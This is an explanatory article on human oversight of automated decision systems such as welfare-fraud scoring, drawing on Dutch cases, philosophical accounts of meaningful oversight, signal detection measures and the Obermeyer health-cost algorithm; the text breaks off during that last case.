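# Human oversight of automated decisions when supervisors lack context

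## Automated decisions, their supervisors and the argument about missing context

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people or actions, usually by computing a score and applying a cut-off. Banks use such systems to approve loans, hospitals to pick out patients for extra care, and welfare offices to choose whose claims to investigate. A wrong decision can seriously harm the person it affects, so laws and company policies often require human oversight, which means assigning someone to watch the system and step in to prevent harm. This relies on that person noticing when something is wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against taking that for granted.

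A more specific complaint about oversight is that the people who build and monitor these systems are often specialists in statistics and software, who can miss problems outside their fields. A system can do well on every number they watch and still treat people unfairly, break the law or defeat the purpose for which its owner bought it. Critics propose bringing in lawyers, social workers and others who would see what the specialists miss. Their argument sounds plausible, but it combines several claims, which may not all be true.

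### How an automated decision system is made

A hypothetical city benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year and has the staff to investigate 1,000 of them for possible fraud. It commissions a scoring system to choose which 1,000.

The builders first choose a target, the thing the system should predict. No database records fraud itself, so they use a measurable proxy, which is whether a past investigation ended in a finding against the applicant. They then collect several years of investigated applications, with what the office knew at the time (income, household, address history, earlier claims) and the outcome of each. A statistical procedure looks for combinations of facts that went with findings of fraud and turns them into a formula for scoring applications. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses X for the facts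 about a person and Y for the outcome. In this notation, the score estimates R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a finding given those facts. The system flags an application when its score exceeds a cut-off, t.

Amsterdam built a very similar system, described in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city's model was trained on past investigations and used 15 facts about each welfare application to predict whether it was "investigation worthy". It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. Rotterdam's system used 315 inputs, by Lighthouse Reports' count, which 500 decision trees (branching series of questions) combined into a score between 0 and 1. The city referred the highest-scoring tenth for investigation. A system can also be very simple. The Dutch student-grant profile in *Auditing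 a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) calculates its score as R₁ × (R₂ + R₃), where R₁ depends on the type of education and the other two factors on the student's age and distance from the parents' home. A score of 80 or more meant "very high risk".

Liu and colleagues name two usual origins of the cut-off. The first is capacity. The benefits office can handle 1,000 investigations, so its cut-off falls just under the thousandth-highest score. The second is a weighing of errors. Let b be the benefit to the city of catching a fraud, and c the burden of investigating an innocent applicant, including the applicant's distress and staff time. If the probability of fraud is p, an investigation is worthwhile when p × b > (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to p > c / (b + c). An office that considers the benefit of catching one fraud four times as large as the burden of one needless investigation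 should therefore set t at 0.2.

Medicine has had a formula for setting treatment thresholds since 1975, but the literature search in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) indicates that practitioners have generally not used it. For example, guidelines on preventive treatment for women at risk of breast cancer use a risk threshold of 0.017, and the search found no rationale for that figure in the documentation. Even an unexplained threshold always contains a judgement about how much each person's harm counts.

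Once the system runs, the office's statisticians follow it by technical metrics, numbers such as accuracy or error rate by which people build and monitor a system. Suppose that investigating all 10,000 applications would produce 500 findings of fraud. A year's results might look like this:

| | Finding of fraud | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 (true positives) | 700 (false positives) | 1,000 |
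| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 8,800 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The system sorts 9,100 applications correctly, an accuracy of 91%. A system that flagged nobody would reach 95%, so the statisticians also watch other numbers. Of the flagged applications, 30% lead to a finding, against 5% if the office picked at random, and the system wrongly flags 7.4% of the people with nothing to find (700 of 9,500). By these measures the system is useful, though the office can fill in the second row of the table only if it also investigates some unflagged applications. Liu and colleagues observe that developers benchmark most such systems for predictive accuracy, without any mechanism to hold anyone accountable for good results in use.

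### Where a supervisor can stand

A supervisor is anyone with the task of oversight, at whatever level. In the most familiar arrangement, "human in the loop", a person approves each decision. In the invented benefits office, case reviewers do this by opening each flagged file and deciding whether the investigation should go ahead. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override. Amsterdam divided the work further. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of the income department took the final decision. The reviewers in the invented office can spare some of the 700 wrongly flagged people an investigation, but they cannot find the 200 frauds the system missed because nobody reviews the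 9,000 unflagged files.

A supervisor can also watch and intervene only when necessary, which engineers call "human on the loop". For example, the benefits office could let the system send investigation letters by itself while an official monitors the letters and can stop them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that such an official have the authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

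How much a person can do from either position depends on more than the job title. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from the theory of computation to examine whether the human's answer can change the machine's output. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver can stop the process but can't change the route, which the paper calls "trivial monitoring". If the planner offers several routes, the driver makes a real choice at the end. If the driver and planner work out the journey together, the driver can influence the route at many points. By this standard, a case reviewer who sees every flagged file but may only tick "proceed" or "stop" is still a trivial monitor.

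In the remaining position, a supervisor examines the system's results as a whole, including whom it flagged last year, in which districts, and how many of them appealed successfully. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight and contrast it with real-time oversight of single outputs. They add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. A systemic supervisor retrains or redesigns the system instead of overriding a decision. The EDPS suggests auditing a sample of logged decisions, for example 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. In the benefits office, that would mean about 1,000 files, most of which no case reviewer would otherwise open.

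The people in these positions are typically either experts in the field or trained in how AI systems fail, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). In the benefits office, experienced caseworkers review the files, and the statisticians examine the results as a whole because they have the data.

### Faults that no metric shows

The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, expects the overseers of a high-risk system to be capable of "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". An anomaly can be non-technical, meaning an output or pattern that looks normal by the technical metrics but is unfair, unlawful or contrary to the purpose of the decision, though a statistician will naturally think of a broken data feed or a drop in accuracy. Gaube and colleagues separate technical problems of that sort from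 what they call normative risks, in which a system's behaviour leads to unfair, discriminatory, degrading or privacy-violating outcomes.

The benefits office's formula raises the risk score of anyone who has changed address several times in a year, because frequent moves went with findings of fraud in the past data. Many of these applicants have lost their homes and sleep on friends' sofas. The office withholds payment during an investigation, so the people with the least money go without benefits for weeks. The problem is ethical rather than statistical, since moving house does predict findings of fraud. Lighthouse Reports found a similar tendency in Rotterdam's system, where money problems and drug addiction raised a person's score, although such troubles are often why people need welfare.

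A legal example of missing context is an input that slightly improves the predictions by recording whether the applicant asked for an interpreter. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that advises the Dutch government, has concluded that selecting people as high-risk by their language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. A statistician could study the error rates at length and miss this problem, which a lawyer could spot by reading the list of inputs.

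The strategic instance concerns the council's purpose in paying for the system, which was to stop organised gangs that claim under invented identities and take most of the lost money. In the past data, however, every breach of the rules counts as a finding, and forgotten forms are far more common than gangs. Most of the 300 "true positives" are small slips, and the money recovered does not cover the investigators' wages. This confusion also has a real precedent in Rotterdam, where the "fraud" label covered both deliberate and unintentional violations.

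The three instances above are neither software bugs nor plain prediction errors. A bug makes a program depart from its specification, as when the system reads monthly income as weekly income. A programmer can find the fault by comparing the program with the specification, and the repair restores what the builders intended. In the three instances, the software already does exactly what they intended. A prediction error occurs when an investigation clears one of the 700; everybody expected such errors, and the metrics include them. A non-technical anomaly may involve no mistaken prediction. An applicant whom the system flagged partly for needing an interpreter may well have committed fraud, but that does not make the use of language lawful.

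What the statistics can show depends on what the office chooses to measure. If the statisticians count false positives separately for people who need interpreters, their reports will show any unequal burden on that group. Amsterdam counted errors by group, but somebody still had to decide which comparison mattered. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the city's first model wrongly flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch and 25.86% of the Dutch. Among the people it flagged, the flag was wrong for 39.60% of the Dutch and 33.33% of the non-Dutch. The city chose a third measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because of the harm that a needless investigation does. That reason came from context, meaning knowledge of the case, the people affected, the law or the organisation's aims that the system's data do not contain.

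### The argument in four premises

The complaint about specialists can now take a more exact form.

1. Technical metrics leave out things that matter.
2. People trained to optimise those metrics tend not to look beyond them.
3. A supervisor can catch only what he or she has the context to recognise.
4. People from other disciplines supply that context.

Therefore, oversight by technical specialists alone is not meaningful.

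Parts of this argument have well-known defenders. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, holds that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, which is a strong version of premise 1. In Cursor's interview *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts objects to applying "some optimization on top" instead of addressing the deeper causes of discrimination, which is close to premise 2. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, supports premise 4, arguing that Rotterdam could have identified its system's biases before launch by examining the system's categories against the history of Dutch welfare.

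The argument has gaps. Premise 2 is about attention and premise 3 is about knowledge, but neither rules out a statistician who spent ten years processing claims before learning to code. The conclusion requires two further premises, that the specialists in question lack the context and that oversight which misses non-technical anomalies is not "meaningful". Premise 4 is not needed for the conclusion, since specialists might be blind to these faults even if nobody else saw them any better. It supports the remedy, cross-disciplinary review, in which people from several fields examine a system, sometimes together with those it affects.

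Even if context is necessary, as premise 3 holds, it may not be enough. A well-informed reviewer may still show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists undetected errors and unfair outputs among the results of such over-reliance. The benefits office could therefore accept all four premises, hire a lawyer and a social worker, and still miss the same faults.

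Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. For premise 1, this comes from design documents and records of what happened to people after the decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists 47 systems that use predictions to make decisions about individuals. For eight of them, it compares what the developers wanted to know, what the system predicted and what somebody decided as a result.

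Premise 2 is a claim about people, so testing it requires studies of people, either experiments that give specialists and non-specialists the same faulty system or interviews and observation inside technical teams. The results can be hard to interpret. A statistician may see that the interpreter variable is dubious but keep quiet because the office rewards accuracy. The fault would then lie with the incentives rather than the training, and a lawyer under the same incentives might keep quiet too.

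Testing premise 3 means changing what reviewers know while keeping the system and the cases the same. Records of real overrides also help, because they show whether reviewers with private information (context about a particular case that the decision-maker has and the system lacks) improve on the recommendations they reject.

The best test of premise 4 would have mixed groups and groups of specialists examine the same system, and would count their false alarms as well as the faults they found. Case histories are weaker evidence, because a fault is much easier to trace to its origins once its location is known. Van Schie and colleagues, for example, wrote about Rotterdam after journalists had exposed the biases. A historian's warning before launch would be stronger evidence, provided that someone also recorded the warnings that proved wrong.

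## What makes human oversight meaningful

The case against specialists is that their oversight is not "meaningful", so it depends on how that word is defined. A supervisor's ignorance of the law or of poverty does not matter if meaningful oversight only requires somebody at a screen with a working stop button, but it may make the oversight inadequate if the supervisor has to prevent harm. Lawmakers and regulators have their own tests of meaningful involvement, but philosophers and psychologists have examined what a supervisor needs to know in more depth.

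### Four conditions on the supervisor

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and take the main objective of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that a person needs four things to reduce risk reliably, and that a supervisor is effective if and only if he or she has all four.

Causal power is "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to whatever is at stake. A stop button may give the supervisor of a factory robot this power. For software that assesses university applications, the supervisor may only need to be able to disregard the output and report the problem to the provider. "Pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or interventions that the workplace ignores by default, do not count.

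Supervisors have epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They must know that a risk exists and which action would reduce it. That takes some understanding of what the system is doing, what an intervention would cause and which result would be best. Sterz and colleagues add that it sometimes includes knowledge of "normative, social, or cultural domains", which a supervisor needs to assess certain risks correctly. The definition can therefore include what the critics of specialists call context. Supervisors need enough knowledge to achieve the objectives of the job, not perfect knowledge.

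A supervisor has self-control if they "can decide for any path of action" in the situation and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep removes self-control, and a dull job can too. Even the most conscientious supervisor will start to daydream while watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which nothing happens.

A supervisor with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving other people's interests due weight. A racist who overrides a university's admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may have power, knowledge and self-control but still endanger applicants. Ordinary working conditions can also spoil intentions. A supervisor who has to file a report after every override may let doubtful decisions stand to avoid explaining an override. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check a system's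 marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Such conditions are unlikely to keep people motivated.

Sterz and colleagues adapt a view from the philosophy of responsibility, on which causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Their formula for effective oversight is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It also implies that supervisors who lack the relevant knowledge are not morally responsible for the harm they fail to prevent.

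A case reviewer in the invented benefits office can prevent an investigation by ticking "stop". She is rested, has enough time and wants to treat applicants fairly, but she knows nothing about discrimination law. She receives a file whose first page lists the main reasons for the flag, including that the applicant asked for an interpreter. She reads this, finds it unremarkable and ticks "proceed". She meets three of the four conditions but lacks epistemic access, so her oversight of the risk of discrimination is ineffective. If the system had misread a monthly income as weekly, she would have noticed from the payslips, and her oversight of that risk would have been effective. Certifying a reviewer as effective therefore makes little sense without naming the risk.

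Legal knowledge would be of limited help to her. She could spare this applicant, but the interpreter variable would go on raising other people's scores, because her veto applies to one file and the fault is in the formula. She would also need a way to report the variable to somebody with the authority to remove it. Chiodo and colleagues object that accounts of this kind stay abstract and do not distinguish between the ways of connecting a person to a machine. The objection is fair, but the definition of causal power can accommodate it if one specifies in each case what the supervisor can change.

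The word "sufficient" is a harder problem. Sterz and colleagues leave it vague on purpose, since oversight in a factory and in a welfare office requires different levels of knowledge, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They do not specify how much is enough in a given setting, so two people could accept the whole definition and still disagree about whether a reviewer with one afternoon of legal training meets it.

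### Judging oversight by its results

One way to settle such disagreements is to look at what the oversight achieves. Gaube and colleagues, who include two members of Sterz's team, count only deliberate efforts to reduce risk as oversight. They judge its effectiveness by "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms".

Human oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when caseworkers choose files by hand because the server is down. Error detection means identifying inadequate outputs while the system appears to be working, and deciding whether to override them. Synergy requires the supervisor to override bad outputs and leave good ones alone, reliably enough that the person and the system do better together than either would alone. Only synergy fully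 accounts for the harm supervisors cause by interfering with sound decisions.

Measuring results can credit a reviewer for an accident, though it appeals to offices that want to know whether their reviewers are worth their wages. Suppose another reviewer cancels every investigation with a file longer than 30 pages to save time. Translated documents make files longer, so he happens to cancel many of the investigations that the interpreter variable caused. Discrimination falls, and he does well when measured by harm reduced. But he fails two of the four conditions, because he neither knows about the risk nor cares about it.

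Gaube and colleagues could reply that cancelling long files is not a deliberate attempt to reduce risk, and so is not oversight. That seems right, but it makes oversight depend on the supervisor's intentions again. His intentions would matter as soon as the office began to store translations separately, because the files would shrink and his accidental protection of these applicants would end.

### Control without anyone at the screen

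In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) begin from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which governments and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it was. They argue that having a person in the loop does not guarantee control, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence what matters. They extend a theory of when people control their own actions, by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, to actions that people carry out through machines. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

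The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond to the facts and human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Its decisions should depend on them, so that a relevant difference in the reasons or facts could change the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that distinguishes photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It does well because most of the wolves stand in snow, but it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits formula has the same weakness when it raises the score of someone who has moved house four times. Moving to hide from investigators is a reason to investigate an applicant and being evicted is not, but the formula would give both applicants the same score. The reviewer who goes by the length of the file also fails to respond to the relevant reasons.

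The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment, as it does with a drunk driver who could not drive safely but had chosen to drink. Considering earlier moments fills a gap in the account by Sterz and colleagues, which covers what a supervisor knows when the decision comes up. The reviewer in the benefits office is partly responsible for her ignorance if she skipped a course on discrimination law, but if the office never offered one, responsibility traces back to the manager who gave her the job.

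Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A benefits office could easily end up in the same position. Its statisticians know that asking for an interpreter raises the score, but they consider the law another department's business. Its director expects to answer for the system but has never seen the list of inputs. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the formula and the responsibility that comes with it, so hiring a lawyer would not be enough.

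Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision. On this account, control can come from designers, commanders or legislators as well as operators, though some critics of autonomous weapons insist on an operator who decides shortly before each attack. A system can also do wrong while under meaningful human control. For example, a commander might carry out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon is under such control because it responds to the commander's reasons and the commander is clearly responsible.

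The three accounts lead to different conclusions about a civilian version of this case. A council wants fewer immigrants on benefits. Its director knows that the interpreter variable singles them out, and keeps it for that reason. She appoints the well-meaning reviewer who knows no law for appearances. The reasoning of the weapons example implies that the system is under meaningful human control, because it does what the director wants and she understands what it does. Neither woman is an effective supervisor under the four conditions, since the reviewer lacks knowledge and the director lacks fitting intentions. The oversight has achieved nothing when measured by harm reduced.

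The verdict on control is disputable, because tracking refers to the relevant moral reasons, and those may be the reasons in anti-discrimination law rather than the director's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. But their account mainly helps identify who is in charge, whereas the complaint about specialists is that nobody protects the applicants. The conditions on the supervisor and the measure of harm address that complaint better.

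### A number for missing context

Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A supervisor who lacks context can fail at the first step or the last. A file that lists four addresses but doesn't mention an eviction leaves the supervisor without the right information. The reviewer who read about the interpreter had the information and noticed it, but did not know what it meant.

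The effect on her decisions can be the same in both cases, and signal detection theory offers a way to measure it. The theory describes how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to supervisors who look for unfair as well as inaccurate outputs. Here the signal is a faulty decision. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty decisions that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of sound decisions that she overrides. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which uses the theory to test how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the two standard formulas:

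d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer separates faulty decisions from sound ones. The criterion, c, reflects how much evidence she requires before overriding a decision. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes an observer whose d′ is zero as "unable to distinguish between signal and noise". By this measure, a reviewer lacks context for a given kind of fault when she overrides decisions with that fault no more often than sound ones.

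Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them faulty, and an override corrects a faulty decision but spoils a sound one. One reviewer has no context and overrides 5% of the decisions, in effect at random. Another has context and overrides 60% of the faulty decisions and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions corrected | 10 | 120 |
| Faulty decisions missed | 190 | 80 |
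| Sound decisions spoiled | 490 | 490 |
| Total overrides | 500 | 610 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 680 | 570 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 1.90 |

The informed reviewer is far better at finding faults, but both reviewers leave more wrong decisions than the original 200. Sound decisions outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate turns many sound decisions into wrong ones. Whether the review is worthwhile therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

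Suppose a faulty decision is w times as harmful as a sound decision that has been spoiled. The informed reviewer reduces harm if 120w is greater than 490, so w must exceed about 4.1. That is plausible if the faults leave families without money for food and a spoiled decision only lets a small overpayment through, but much less plausible if a spoiled decision sends an innocent person into a long investigation.

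The reviewer without context reduces harm only if 10w is greater than 490, so w must exceed 49. But if faults were that harmful, the office would do better still to reverse all 10,000 decisions or scrap the system. Overriding a random share q of the decisions changes the total harm by q × (9,800 − 200w). It is therefore best to override nothing if w is below 49 and everything if w is above 49, so a fixed rule does at least as well as her judgement whatever the stakes. Measured by harm, her review cannot be meaningful, even though she corrects ten faults and could describe every one of them to an auditor.

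The informed reviewer could also do more good with the knowledge she has. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the threshold that maximises expected value, which in this setting is:

β* = (sound decisions ÷ faulty decisions) × (V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)

The V terms are the values of leaving a sound decision alone (CR, for "correct rejection") and of correcting a faulty one (H, for "hit"). The C terms are the harms of a false alarm and of a miss. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β* is 49, so the reviewer should override only when what she sees is at least 49 times as likely in a faulty file as in a sound one. On the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, she would correct about 27 faults and spoil about 13 sound decisions, reducing the number of wrong decisions to 186. Her actual false-alarm rate of 5% would be ideal if a faulty decision were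 about 13 times as harmful as a spoiled one. She cannot work any of this out from the files, so somebody has to tell her how rare the faults are and how harmful the office considers each kind of mistake.

Counting overrides would hardly distinguish the two reviewers, since one made 500 and the other 610. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) contains a related criticism of research on AI assistance, which often measures accuracy and agreement with the system and so misses how the assistance shifts people's threshold for evidence. An office could estimate its reviewers' sensitivity by planting files with known faults among the real ones. If it plants only a few, a reviewer may catch them all, and the formula for d′ then gives infinity. The usual correction adds half a hit and one file, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The 60% in the example is invented, and only experiments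 can show what informed reviewers catch.

Planting faults requires someone to decide what counts as a fault, and in questions of fairness that is often what people dispute. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that sells software for selecting job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups as the standard for detecting unfairness. It is unclear whether that standard would bind the employer's supervisor. In the benefits office, the statisticians might write the list of faults and count every flag that led to a finding of fraud as sound. A lawyer who overrode flags because of the interpreter variable would then be marked down for false alarms, and could score lower than the colleague who noticed nothing. Signal detection theory can show whether a reviewer recognises the faults on a list, but people with context have to write the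 list.

### When the supervisor takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot recognise a fault may still have to answer for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

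One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the coverage concentrated on them and neglected the control room's designers and the managers who had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

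Rules can settle who is at fault before anything goes wrong. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to a confused crew, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Because the autopilot had met its standard, only the pilots could count as having failed. A benefits office does the same thing if, under its rules, the system only advises and the reviewer decides. Every unlawful investigation is then the reviewer's mistake by definition, and nobody has a reason to examine the formula.

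In some cases it is less clear how much control the supervisor had. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking down, possibly at her phone. She could have braked, so she had some control. But the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. When Elish was writing, it was the driver who faced possible criminal charges.

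The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while the technician's screen showed that no dose had been delivered. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Discriminatory welfare decisions also tend to come to light slowly, so the press may well blame the system there too. The reviewer is more exposed inside the office, because her approval is on the file and an applicant who complains will probably be told that a member of staff made the decision.

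### Reasons to keep a person who catches little

All of this assumes that supervisors are there to prevent harm, but people may want a human involved for other reasons. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe the many roles that person might play. They want regulators to choose among these roles instead of adding a person without deciding what that person is for.

One reason for human oversight is dignity. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) discusses the role of dignity in data protection law on automated decisions. Losing one's income is serious, and it can be degrading to lose it through a process in which no human considered one's situation. A right to be heard reflects the same idea, that the applicant is owed a chance to explain herself to someone, even if the explanation changes nothing.

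Another reason comes from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whose article *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* is reviewed in the online journal Jotwell. They accept that the practical arguments for human judgement are valid today, but ask what reason would remain if machines became good enough to defeat them. They argue that in a democracy, whoever dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. Unlike a formula, a caseworker could lose her job and apply for benefits next year, so the argument would hold even if the formula made fewer mistakes than she does.

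Neither reason applies to a reviewer who overrides at random. To be heard, an applicant needs someone who can understand what she says and act on it, so a hearing requires causal power and at least some epistemic access. A reviewer whose random veto happens to help her has neither understood what she said nor acted on it. The reviewer in the benefits office also works alone with the files, and applicants may not know that the reviewer exists. If the office tells applicants that a person decides each case when the reviewer approves whatever the system proposes, it misleads them, which does not serve their dignity.

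The case is better for an official who meets each applicant before an investigation starts. Suppose she corrects only 10 of the 200 faulty decisions but wrongly changes hardly any sound ones. Her work is a weak safeguard, because 190 people still suffer from a faulty decision, but it may well be worthwhile as a hearing, and some applicants will tell her things that are not in the file. The office should describe her work as a hearing and make somebody else responsible for checking the formula, since an applicant who has never seen the list of inputs cannot complain about the interpreter variable.

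## What a technical metric leaves out

An official who checks the benefits office's formula will probably begin with its technical metrics. Premise 1 of the argument against specialists is that these metrics leave out things that matter. Every metric leaves out most of the world, so the premise is worth arguing about only if a system can do well on its metrics while doing serious wrong.

### How a good score can go with a bad decision

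The office wants to find fraud, but its system predicts findings against applicants. Let Y* be the thing the office intends to predict, and Y the outcome in its records. For an applicant with the facts x,

E[Y* | x] = E[Y | x] + g(x)

where E means the expected value and g(x) is the gap between the intended target and the measured one. Accuracy and error rates compare the scores with Y, so they carry no information about g. A gap that is the same for everybody does little harm, because the applicants come out in the same order either way. The trouble starts when it varies. Suppose one applicant has a 40% chance of a finding, all of it from forgotten forms, and another has a 20% chance, all of it from invented identities. The first has a gap of −0.4 and no chance of fraud, the second has no gap, and the system sends the investigators to the first.

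Measurement specialists discuss this gap as a question of construct validity, which Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, defines as "the degree to which the algorithm predicts the construct that was intended". A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as need, ability or fraud. The idea comes from psychological testing, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied it to computational systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises the components they distinguish, including content validity (the measure captures all relevant aspects of the construct) and convergent validity (it correlates with other measurements of the same construct). Coston concentrates on discriminant validity, which requires that the measure not capture something else. A fraud score that mostly picks out disorganised people would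 lack it. Testing the score against more findings from the same office could not expose the fault, because the score was trained on the same proxy.

The gap is especially hard to see when the data record past decisions. Coston recalls an admissions system at St George's Medical School that learned to screen out women and racial minorities by following the pattern of earlier admissions decisions. Such a system is counted as accurate when it agrees with the earlier selectors, so it scores higher the more closely it reproduces their prejudices.

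Arrest records have a similar defect, since they depend on the police as well as the offender. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But the same person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime, and a statistician with only the arrest figures would see only the improvement.

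Averages can hide a fault even when the target is right. Suppose that 500 of the 9,500 benefits applicants whose claims have nothing wrong with them need an interpreter, and that the system flagged 150 of those 500. That is 30%, compared with 6.1% of the other 9,000, but the office's reports show only the overall rate of 7.4%. SCORE2, a European formula for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, is a real example. Its developers calibrated it to the average risk in each of four regions, and *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites Dutch analyses in which it underperformed for people of low socioeconomic status and for people of non-Dutch origin.

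A metric can also stay in use after the aim behind it has changed. Suppose the council decides to forgive small slips, which account for 240 of the 300 findings. Only 60 of the 1,000 investigations now achieve anything the council wants, but the office still reports a success rate of 30% because nobody has changed the definition of a finding.

### Cost in place of need

A well-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to find patients for "high-risk care management". This programme gives people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The algorithm gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients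 above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, as well as data on the patients' later health. Researchers usually have to study such products without that access. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

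The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At each risk score R, the researchers compared the two groups' later costs, C, and their health, H. An algorithm without racial bias in this sense would satisfy

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white] and E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly equal costs, but the Black patients were much sicker. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

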